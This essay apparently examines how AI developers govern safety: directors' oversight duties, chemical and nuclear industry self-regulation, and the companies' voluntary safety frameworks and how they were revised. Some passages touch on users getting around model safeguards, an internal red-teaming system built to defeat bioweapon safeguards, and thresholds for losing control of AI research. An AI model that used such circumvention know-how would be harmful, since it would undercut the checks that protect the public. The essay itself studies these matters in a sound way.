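A director doesn't have to understand every detail of how a model was trained. But suppose the safety team finds that a model can help an amateur shut down a hospital's computers, and the chief executive tells the board only that testing went well. The board's ignorance would be a defence if it had required management to report such findings and the chief executive hid this one, but much less convincing if it had never asked for test results. After *McDonald's*, the chief executive and the head of safety could also face claims for withholding a serious warning from the board.

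Whether a warning counts as a red flag depends on how specific and serious it is, and on whether the directors knew about it. A general prediction that AI could be catastrophic would not be enough, because it does not show that anything is wrong at their company. A test showing that their own model helps with a deadly attack is much closer to Blue Bell's positive listeria results. Other strong candidates are a model breaking into another organisation's computers during testing, an outside evaluator reporting that a safeguard does not work, and the head of safety resigning over a specific danger. A disaster like the Lion Air crash would be the clearest warning.

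Once a red flag reaches the board, directors have to respond, but they don't have to choose the safest response. In the example, they could read the safety team's report, question its estimates, accept the 1% risk and release the model. As long as the release was legal, the oversight claim would probably fail even if disaster followed. Directors who received the same report and never discussed it would be much more likely to lose. The test pushes boards to find out about risks and respond to them, but still lets them take a gamble that is bad for society.

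### What an oversight suit cannot do

An oversight suit covers only harm to the company. If the disaster in the example happened, the suit would cover the $50 billion that the developer had to pay but not the other $450 billion in harm. Shareholders would have nothing to recover after a near miss that didn't cost the company anything.

Whether the company has to pay depends largely on other areas of law, especially negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that American courts may use voluntary AI safety standards to decide what reasonable care requires. It cites a 1932 case in which a court faulted a tugboat owner for operating without a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. The case shows that a developer can be negligent even if its competitors are equally careless, but it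 does not settle whether courts would treat any particular AI standard as the measure of reasonable care.

Any money recovered goes to the company. Boeing's insurers paid the settlement to Boeing, minus up to $29.7 million for the shareholders' lawyers, and the families of the dead had to seek compensation separately. The directors paid nothing. Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021) put the cost of the crashes to the company at more than $20 billion, so the settlement covered little more than 1% of it. If a disaster bankrupted an AI developer, money recovered from its directors would go to its creditors, including victims with injury claims. But directors' insurance and personal wealth would cover only a tiny part of a loss in the tens of billions.

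The suit also comes after the harm, often by years. Blue Bell's customers fell ill in early 2015, a shareholder sued in 2017, and the case settled in 2020. Selling the company can also end a suit. Massey's shareholders asked Strine to block its sale to Alpha Natural Resources, partly because they feared losing their claims. He refused, and in 2017 the Court of Chancery dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs no longer owned Massey shares and the right to sue its former directors had passed to the buyer. An AI startup that sold itself after a disaster could leave its shareholders in the same position.

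### Access to company records since 2025

Shareholders need evidence to get past the procedural obstacle. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation statute lets them inspect company records for a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing. Blue Bell's minutes were useful evidence because they barely mentioned food safety. The law firm Weil Gotshal advises boards to document their safety work in a form they can give shareholders on request (*Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021).

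In March 2025 Delaware narrowed this right. Shareholders must now describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose. The statute mainly covers formal documents, such as board and committee minutes and the materials directors received for their decisions. To get other records, such as emails, a shareholder generally has to show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary. If the company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the closest equivalent.

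Shareholders can still bring a suit like Blue Bell's, because they can still inspect board minutes and see that safety is never mentioned. The change is a bigger obstacle to claims that directors ignored a warning. If a safety researcher warned a director by email or chat, and the minutes do not mention it, shareholders may never find out. The amendments give careful boards another reason to keep good minutes, but they also help boards that keep their most troubling conversations out of the formal record.

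There is no public record of an oversight suit over model safety against the board of OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta's directors settled an oversight suit in 2025, but it concerned users' privacy. OpenAI and Anthropic were privately held during their early growth, their investors had little reason to sue, and neither company had suffered a loss comparable to Blue Bell's or Boeing's. Anthropic's listing has since made a suit more likely, because anyone can now buy a share and an oversight claim requires no minimum shareholding, unlike a claim over the balance of interests.

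## Chemical and nuclear companies that policed themselves

Oversight suits come only after the harm, so much of the daily work of preventing disasters falls to regulators and to companies' own rules. American chemical manufacturers and nuclear utilities turned to self-regulation long before AI developers did, each after a notorious accident. The chemical industry's programme did not reduce its members' pollution and may have increased it. The nuclear programme probably made reactors safer, although nobody has measured its effect as carefully.

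### Responsible Care after Bhopal

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of every chemical company. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In industry polls, only people living within a few miles of a plant distinguished one company from another, so a careful company could do little on its own to protect its reputation.

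In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, launched Responsible Care and required all its members to join. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices on subjects such as pollution, plant safety and transport. The codes specified the procedures companies should have but set no targets for results. For example, the pollution code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying their size, so a company could comply by using less office paper.

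Each company assessed its own progress once a year, its chief executive signed the result, and no outsider had to check it. Antitrust law limits the penalties that competitors can agree to impose on one another. The association could still expel a member that kept ignoring the codes, but it never did in its first decade. One of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".

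Some scholars expected the programme to work anyway, because executives would be embarrassed to lag behind their peers and companies would learn from each other. Others predicted that bad polluters would join to improve their image and then do as little as possible. King and Lenox (2000) tested these predictions in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, following 3,606 chemical facilities from about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. In 1990, 130 of the companies belonged to the programme.

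The data came from the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database where factories must report their emissions of listed chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by how dangerous it was, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. They predicted each facility's emissions from its size and line of business, and scored the facility by how far its actual emissions were above or below that prediction.

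Members polluted more than similar companies when the programme began, and from 1990 to 1996 they improved their scores more slowly than non-members. The yearly gap was small, about a twentieth of the typical spread between companies. But non-members' annual rate of improvement rose by about 11 percentage points from its pre-1990 level, while members' rose by only about 2. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted outside pressure onto companies that had not joined.

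The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period. The association could have presented this drop as proof of success, and only the comparison with non-members shows why that would have been misleading.

### Did the programme attract slow improvers?

Companies chose whether to join, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. Members may have had old plants that were hard to clean up, so they would have improved slowly with or without Responsible Care. The programme would then look useless even if it had helped them. The bias could also run the other way if companies that already planned to cut pollution were more likely to join. King and Lenox tried to deal with this by comparing each company with itself over time. The difference between members and non-members was then no longer statistically significant, but few companies had joined or left after 1990,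 so there was little to compare.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, used instrumental variables, a technique that requires something that makes a company more likely to join Responsible Care but has no other effect on the plant being studied. Suppose Dow Chemical owns one plant in New Jersey and another in Louisiana, and regulators force it to clean up the New Jersey plant. Joining becomes cheaper for Dow, because it has already done some of what the programme asks. Membership covers the whole company, so the Louisiana plant joins too, although nothing about that plant has changed. If the Louisiana plant then pollutes more or less than similar plants whose owners had no such reason to join, membership is the likely cause.

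The study covered 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies between 1988 and 2001. Membership in the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with equivalent plants outside it. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline.

The technique fails if events in New Jersey affect Louisiana directly. Dow might apply lessons from New Jersey at its other plants, making the programme look better than it was, or move its dirtiest production to Louisiana, making the programme look worse. The published study therefore also used a second set of instruments that doesn't depend on a company's other plants, such as whether the company had belonged to the trade association before Responsible Care existed.

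The size of the increase is uncertain. An earlier draft, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used a smaller sample and found no average effect on pollution relative to plant size, though it found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution under some assumptions. Neither version found that membership reduced pollution on average.

*Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013), a companion study of 2,963 plants, found that members did improve on accidents. A plausible reason is that an explosion wrecks a company's own plant and injures its own workers, whereas pollution mostly harms its neighbours. Shared advice helps a company do what already benefits it, but helps much less when the company bears the cost and outsiders get the benefit. An AI catastrophe would also mostly harm outsiders, so it is more like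 pollution in this respect.

All these results concern the programme before it had outside checks. In 2002 the industry told The Duke Chronicle that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). Certification by independent auditors became mandatory for all participants in 2005, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*. King's business school reports that a federal study directly credited his and Lenox's research with helping to improve the programme (Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*).

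### Nuclear utilities after Three Mile Island

In 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The country's nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) the same year, and every company operating a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. Its members fund it and their executives sit on its board, but it has much more power over them than the chemical association had over its members.

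The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) regularly sends inspectors to each nuclear plant to judge it against standards that often go beyond the law, according to its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). Many of the inspectors are engineers on loan from other utilities, which supplied more than 600 people for short assignments in 2006. The plant gets a written report and a numerical rating, and INPO later checks whether it has fixed the problems. According to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*, a team usually has about 20 members, and every plant receives its grade at a conference of utility chief executives. The head of a badly run utility therefore has to face colleagues who know its grade and whose own business could suffer if one of its reactors failed.

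If a utility doesn't respond, INPO's chief executive takes the matter to the utility's chief executive and then, if necessary, to its board. The last step is to suspend the utility's membership, which would make it harder for the utility to get insurance. As of 2007, INPO had never needed to suspend a member. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a collective insurer for the industry, can also read the inspection reports of the utilities it covers and look for problems that affect whether to insure them.

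The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up the industry's self-regulation. INPO keeps its reports on individual plants confidential but encourages utilities to let the NRC see them. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave its own assessment of a plant to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The best-known study of INPO is Joseph Rees's 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*. The title refers to the utilities' shared fear that an accident at any one plant could ruin them all. According to King and Lenox, Rees judged INPO highly successful at reducing the risk of accidents. He noted that it dealt with few companies, that government regulation limited competition between them, and that the NRC was always there as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

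INPO's own figures show large improvements. In the early 1980s a typical plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced at full power and had six automatic emergency shutdowns a year. By 2007 the median plant produced more than 91%, and most had no automatic shutdowns. Radiation doses and workplace accidents had each fallen by a factor of seven.

These figures have the same weakness as the chemical industry's falling emissions, because they compare an industry only with its own past. All the utilities joined INPO, so there is no similar group of plants outside it for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained experience. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology modelled INPO's effects in 1998 and credited it with fewer unexpected shutdowns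 and more time at full output. INPO probably contributed, given its inspections, the utilities' reasons to obey and the NRC's use of its findings, but nobody can say how much of the improvement it caused.

It also helped INPO that reliable reactors make money. One of its executives told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million. A utility that followed INPO's advice could therefore expect to recoup some of the cost, which was less true of a chemical company that cut its emissions.

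Close inspection still missed some problems. In 2002, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio was found to have serious corrosion in the lid of its reactor vessel. INPO traced the problem partly to a poor safety culture and told every other plant to study the case.

Camacho reports that by April 2026 only one of the nine startups in a federal pilot programme for advanced reactors had joined INPO's programme for reactor suppliers, though others said they might. An adviser to one startup, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit to a system built around large reactors. The NRC also plans to inspect existing plants less often, and its chair justifies this by citing the industry's strong safety culture. If INPO works partly because utilities fear the NRC, a weaker NRC could eventually make INPO less effective.

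### When companies keep their promises

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act that had promised to police their own compliance. Facilities were more likely to keep the promise if regulators watched them and their competitors closely, and less likely if they had made it under an explicit threat of punishment. Those with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to keep it.

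The finding about threats and King and Lenox's conclusion that self-regulation probably needs sanctions can both be true. A company can know that regulators will find and punish violations even if it didn't make its promise to escape a particular penalty. A company that signs up only to get out of trouble has little reason to do more than sign. INPO fits both findings, because its members expect close inspection and know they can be suspended, yet it has rarely had to threaten anyone.

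### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

The two industries suggest several conditions for successful self-regulation, and AI developers meet only some of them.

| Condition | Responsible Care before outside certification | INPO | AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanctions | Expulsion, never used | Suspension, which would threaten insurance | No industry body can stop a developer from operating |
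| Shared reputation | Strong | Very strong | Partial |
| Observable performance | Public emissions data, but no checks on the codes | Inspections, ratings and counts of shutdowns | Good for released models, poor for internal ones |
| Credible regulator | Enforced the law, not the codes | Can shut a plant | New and limited |
| Weak competition | No | Yes, at first | No |

A nuclear utility needs insurance, so losing access to it would hurt. An AI developer expelled from an industry body could still rent computers, raise money and sell its models. Insurers could gain similar power over AI developers as they have over utilities if a law or large customers required insurance against catastrophic harm, but they would need a way to price a disaster that has never happened. Antitrust law could also make it risky for developers to agree to delay models or punish a company that refused.

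A shared reputation gives companies a reason to start a programme but doesn't ensure that it works. Chemical companies shared a reputation too, but King and Lenox point out that their association wanted to protect the industry's image, which it could improve through publicity without reducing pollution. A major AI disaster would probably bring new rules and public anger on every developer, much as a meltdown would on every nuclear utility. A smaller failure might send customers to a competitor. Some developers advertise themselves as more careful than the rest and could benefit from a competitor's embarrassment.

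The commission that investigated the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill wanted offshore drillers to have a safety institute separate from the American Petroleum Institute, because it considered the API unfit to police the industry after its history of lobbying against regulation. Oil Change International's *API is compromised says Deepwater report* quotes this part of the commission's report. INPO doesn't lobby for nuclear power, while the chemical association ran Responsible Care alongside its lobbying. An AI industry safety body would be more credible if it didn't lobby.

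In one way, performance is easier to observe in AI than in nuclear power. Anyone can test a released model and publish the results, whereas the public cannot test a reactor. Outsiders know much less about unreleased models, the safeguards around them and the incidents a company does not disclose. They also lack an agreed measure of danger as simple as the number of a reactor's emergency shutdowns. Reactors change slowly, so an inspector's experience stays useful for years, whereas a new model may have abilities that last year's tests did not cover.

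AI companies would find it hard to copy INPO's method of borrowing inspectors from other companies. INPO's members promise not to use what they learn for commercial advantage, and that promise was easier to trust when utilities barely competed. An AI developer would be reluctant to show its training methods to a competitor's engineers, so its inspectors would have to come from an independent organisation or a government. They would need the technical skill to understand what they saw and enough access to notice what the developer left out.

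The comparison with nuclear power is weakest on competition. A utility that shut a reactor for repairs in the 1980s lost money but usually kept its customers, whereas an AI developer that delays a model may lose customers to its competitors. INPO survived the later deregulation of electricity markets, which suggests that companies can cooperate on safety while competing. But its inspections and links to insurers were well established by then, and AI developers would have to build theirs while already competing.

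Self-regulation is easier in AI because there are few companies at the frontier, so their chief executives could all meet and would notice if one stayed away. But newcomers can catch up, including foreign companies with no reason to join an American body. A regulator could get some of them to join. Utilities need the NRC's permission to run a reactor, so INPO's warnings to the NRC carry weight. State AI laws have begun to create legal duties, but American developers still don't need a licence to train or release a model, so an industry inspector who found a dangerous model would have no comparable agency to report it to.

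## AI companies' voluntary safety commitments since 2023

Since 2023, AI developers have made many public promises about safety, some to governments and some in their own frameworks, though they have no inspectors like those of the nuclear industry. Critics often accuse them of breaking these promises, which can mean several things. Suppose a company promises to test every model for three months before release. If it releases one after two months, it has broken the promise. If it first changes its policy to require only two months, it has rewritten the promise. If it had promised only "appropriate testing", nobody could prove that two months was too short.

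Under California's 2025 law, a developer may face a penalty for breaking its published framework, but not for rewriting it beforehand. The state has little to enforce if the framework is vague.

### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 the White House announced eight commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including IBM and Nvidia, joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to have people inside and outside the company test their models for dangerous abilities (red-teaming), to share information about risks with each other and with governments, and to protect their unreleased model weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who steals them can run it. The companies also promised to reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-generated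 audio and images, publish their models' abilities and limits, research risks to society, and use AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

The White House commitments were to last until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The July 2023 text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so companies could keep selling their existing models without meeting the commitments. For companies that joined in September, the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than each company's own best. It set no penalties and created no system for checking compliance.

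In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. Each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the threshold at which a severe risk becomes intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. Each company promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that threshold. These commitments were far more specific than the White House text, but each company chose its own thresholds, and again there was no penalty for breaking the commitments.

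At least one signatory, Z.ai, still had not published a framework by mid-2026, according to the *AI Safety Index* (2026), a scorecard by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The institute was also still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Z.ai's failure is an unusually clear broken promise because the promise had a deadline and anyone could check whether the framework existed.

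### Scoring the White House commitments

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme for detecting insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if these showed the company had done what it promised. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

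The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cutoff. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association concerned with safety, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the other ten companies. Membership may not explain the gap, because the members include the largest AI developers, while some of the other signatories mostly don't build models like theirs and had less reason to do what the commitments describe.

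Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. (The study gives the average as 22.9% in one passage, but its individual scores fit 17%.) Only Anthropic documented a programme against insider threats. Companies averaged 34% on rewarding outsiders who report flaws. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. Every company published its models' capabilities, which also helps to promote them.

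A company can score low without having broken its promise. The companies agreed to publish evidence only under the commitment on public reporting, and they have good reasons not to describe exactly how they protect their model weights. High scores can also mislead. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated content, partly because half of them made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. Meta earned its point on child protection for working with child safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues question whether such vague commitments mean anything.

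The study also can't show that the commitments changed how the companies behaved, because nobody knows what the companies would have done without them. The chemical industry's falling emissions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### Anthropic's policy before 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was much more specific. The first version, from September 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more dangerous, in steps called AI Safety Levels (ASL). PC Gamer quotes the original wording, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. The pledge did not depend on what competitors did. Version 2.0, from October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards.

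When Anthropic published version 2.0 of the policy, it also admitted some small breaches, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on the policy's web page. It had finished one round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and some tests had left out basic techniques for bringing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The admission counts in Anthropic's favour, because outsiders would probably never have discovered the breaches, but the company responded partly by relaxing the deadline it had missed. It extended the deadline to six months, explaining that the shorter one led to rushed testing.

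Anthropic loosened other safety rules before they applied. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each new safety level before it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025 it changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer had to protect model weights from sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model covered by that standard. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that at this level the main danger came from large numbers of users getting around its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but Anthropic made it just before the stricter rule would have taken effect.

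### Version 3.0 and the pledge to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy.

| | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| If safeguards fall behind | Pause, whatever competitors do | Delay only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| Strongest safeguards for future models | Required of Anthropic | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Plans for better safeguards | Safeguards due at set capability thresholds | Public goals, on which Anthropic grades itself |
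| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | A report on overall risk every three to six months, with outside review in some cases |

In its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic makes recommendations for the industry but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It describes its own safety goals as "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, though this promise lasts only as long as Anthropic believes it has a significant lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures that Anthropic has not yet matched. Neither covers a careless competitor close behind, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said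 that leading American developers are often only a few months apart. In the earlier example, fixing a dangerous flaw took three months. If a competitor were two months behind, Anthropic might never have to delay, and if it did, it could abandon the fix once its lead disappeared.

Anthropic's main reason was that safety depends on all developers. If one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, it argued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, which Firstpost reported. Anthropic's argument, like others based on competition, is stronger for misuse than for accidents, but the new conditions for a delay do not distinguish between the two.

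In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its commitments. He asks why any other company should make such a commitment if Anthropic can't. At least one critic recalls that Anthropic employees repeatedly described the policy to him as binding.

Anthropic revised its promise to pause rather than breaking it. It had always presented the policy as open to revision, and there is no public evidence that the policy required it to pause at the time. But the timing supports its critics. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. A promise to pause matters most when pausing is expensive, and Anthropic withdrew its promise as that point approached. Anyone who joined the company because of the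 pledge lost its protection, just as if Anthropic had broken it.

Some later changes tightened the policy again. Since April 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which elects most of Anthropic's board, has been able to demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The July version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* 3.4, also requires the company to disclose every redaction in its public risk reports. In it, Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations its commitments don't cover, which leaves the decision with the company. The trust's new powers are a firmer safeguard because they belong to someone other than management.

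### The threshold Anthropic met in November 2026

One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which could make other dangers arrive before the safeguards against them. Anthropic set the threshold at a model that could fit two years of progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

Anthropic then revised the definition twice. In April it specified that AI capabilities had to improve twice as fast, and that doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough. In July it added that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools only made up for a slowdown caused by something else. It conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

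METR, a nonprofit research organisation, disagreed with Anthropic about whether the company's models had reached the threshold in Anthropic's policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. METR also estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The margin of error ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so the true figure could be well below or well above a doubling. The estimate also used a different baseline from the one in the policy.

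On 10 November, shortly before its shares began trading, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the filing, in which the company based this decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall progress. A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are consistent because the earlier one concerned a single model, while the later one concerned the company's direction.

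If a model passes this threshold, version 3.0 calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of AI development, systematic tests of the models' behaviour and outside review. It calls for a pause only if one of the two conditions about competitors also applies. Under the older approach, Anthropic would have had to put adequate safeguards in place or stop. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company is considering another update to preserve human control over the development of its models.

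### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework began with a trial version that OpenAI (2023) called a "living document". Under it, OpenAI rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. The company could release a model only if its risk with safeguards in place was medium or below, and could continue developing it only if that risk was high or below.

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It drops persuasion as a tracked category and keeps only the top two levels from the first version, High and Critical. A model rated High must have safeguards before release, and one rated Critical must also have them during development.

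OpenAI also reserved the right to "adjust" its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and remain more protective than the competitor. These conditions are stricter than a simple right to match competitors, but OpenAI still made its commitment depend on what competitors do, ten months before Anthropic did the same. If every developer adopts such a clause, one careless company can give all the others a reason to lower their standards.

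The critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* concludes that the 2025 version is not much of a commitment and notes that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. The framework did contain a stopgap requiring OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards.

That rule became relevant on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI paused some of its work, then classified Astra as Critical on 1 September and began releasing it two days later. It limited the model's most powerful cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Nine months earlier, Axios's *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025)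 had described Critical as the level at which models are unsafe.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI broke its framework. The duty to halt was clear, but the company itself decided when it had specified good enough safeguards, and the 2025 text gave outsiders no standard for checking that decision. In August, OpenAI was already preparing another version of the framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026).

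OpenAI had already published a second, narrower document in May 2026, the Frontier Governance Framework. It explains how the company's practices fit California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) says that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. The new document covers the same four risks as the European code: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its voluntary framework a year earlier. Manipulation overlaps heavily with persuasion, so European rules probably brought that risk back.

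Having two documents may also limit what regulators can enforce. If California's duty to follow a published framework covers only the one written for legal compliance, OpenAI could break its more ambitious promises without penalty. Anthropic also has separate documents. In Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker "frontier compliance framework", which has no binding rules on models used only internally. Still, these documents turn at least some voluntary promises into legal duties.

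### The 2026 scorecard

The Future of Life Institute's index, published in July 2026, covers far more than the White House commitments. Seven experts graded nine companies using evidence on 37 indicators, including model testing, existing harms and whistleblower protections. The existential safety grade reflects how well each company has prepared for losing control of very advanced AI.

| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety |
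|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B− | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | C− | F |
| Z.ai | D− | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached a danger threshold. They also criticised vague frameworks such as xAI's, which had no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a release decision, so the company could cross one without breaking any rule. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

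The index and the White House study rank the same three companies highest but differ greatly in tone. Meta scored 67% in the study and got a D+ in the index. Wang and colleagues gave a point for minimal public evidence of action, whereas the index's reviewers judged whether a company had done enough.

The grades are averages of expert opinion. Each reviewer decided how much weight to give each piece of evidence, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much the panel disagreed. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the grades do not certify how safely any particular model works in practice. The grades cover evidence only up to 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's announcement about Astra.

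The Future of Life Institute, which graded the companies, launched a multimillion-dollar campaign for AI regulation in early 2026, and poor grades for self-regulation help its case. In November it published a statement condemning Anthropic's pursuit of AI that can build itself, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). But it had given Anthropic the best grade four months earlier, so hostility to that company does not explain the ranking.

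### Promises kept at a cost

Companies have also kept promises when doing so was expensive or embarrassing. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 before it had established that the model needed them. Its policy called for the stronger safeguards unless the company could show that the model was far enough from the ASL-3 threshold, which it could not yet do.

METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report, using a private version and extensive internal data that Anthropic provided, and publicly disagreed with the report two weeks before the share listing. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose any removals and say whether the missing material mattered. Anthropic's policy required an outside review only if the trust asked for one, or if the report was heavily redacted and covered a model past the automated research threshold.

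Anthropic has also met at least one of its public goals early. It had promised to build, by January 2027, an internal system that could get around its safeguards on biological and chemical weapons at least as well as all the outside participants in its reward programme combined. Anthropic reports in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) that it finished in October 2026. The goal was specific enough that Anthropic could have clearly failed to meet it, though the company judged its own success.

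Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for its mission. His examples, which Mowshowitz lists, include very strict filtering of biological information, a delay to the Mythos model and a clash with the US Department of War. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices involved sacrifices but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

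In November Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that no incident prompted the decision. Six weeks is a substantial delay when competitors are only months behind, so it is good evidence that Anthropic's current leaders will give up some of the company's lead for safety. It is weaker evidence that the company will keep its promises, because Amodei presented the delay as a choice, which the leaders could have decided against.

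## OpenAI's nonprofit board and the dismissal of Sam Altman

A company's leaders may drop a promise when it becomes expensive. OpenAI's founders tried to prevent this by placing the company under directors who would not profit from breaking its promises. From 2019 to 2025, a charity controlled OpenAI's business, and the charity's directors could overrule investors and dismiss the chief executive. In November 2023, they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him had agreed to leave the board.

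### A charity in charge of a business

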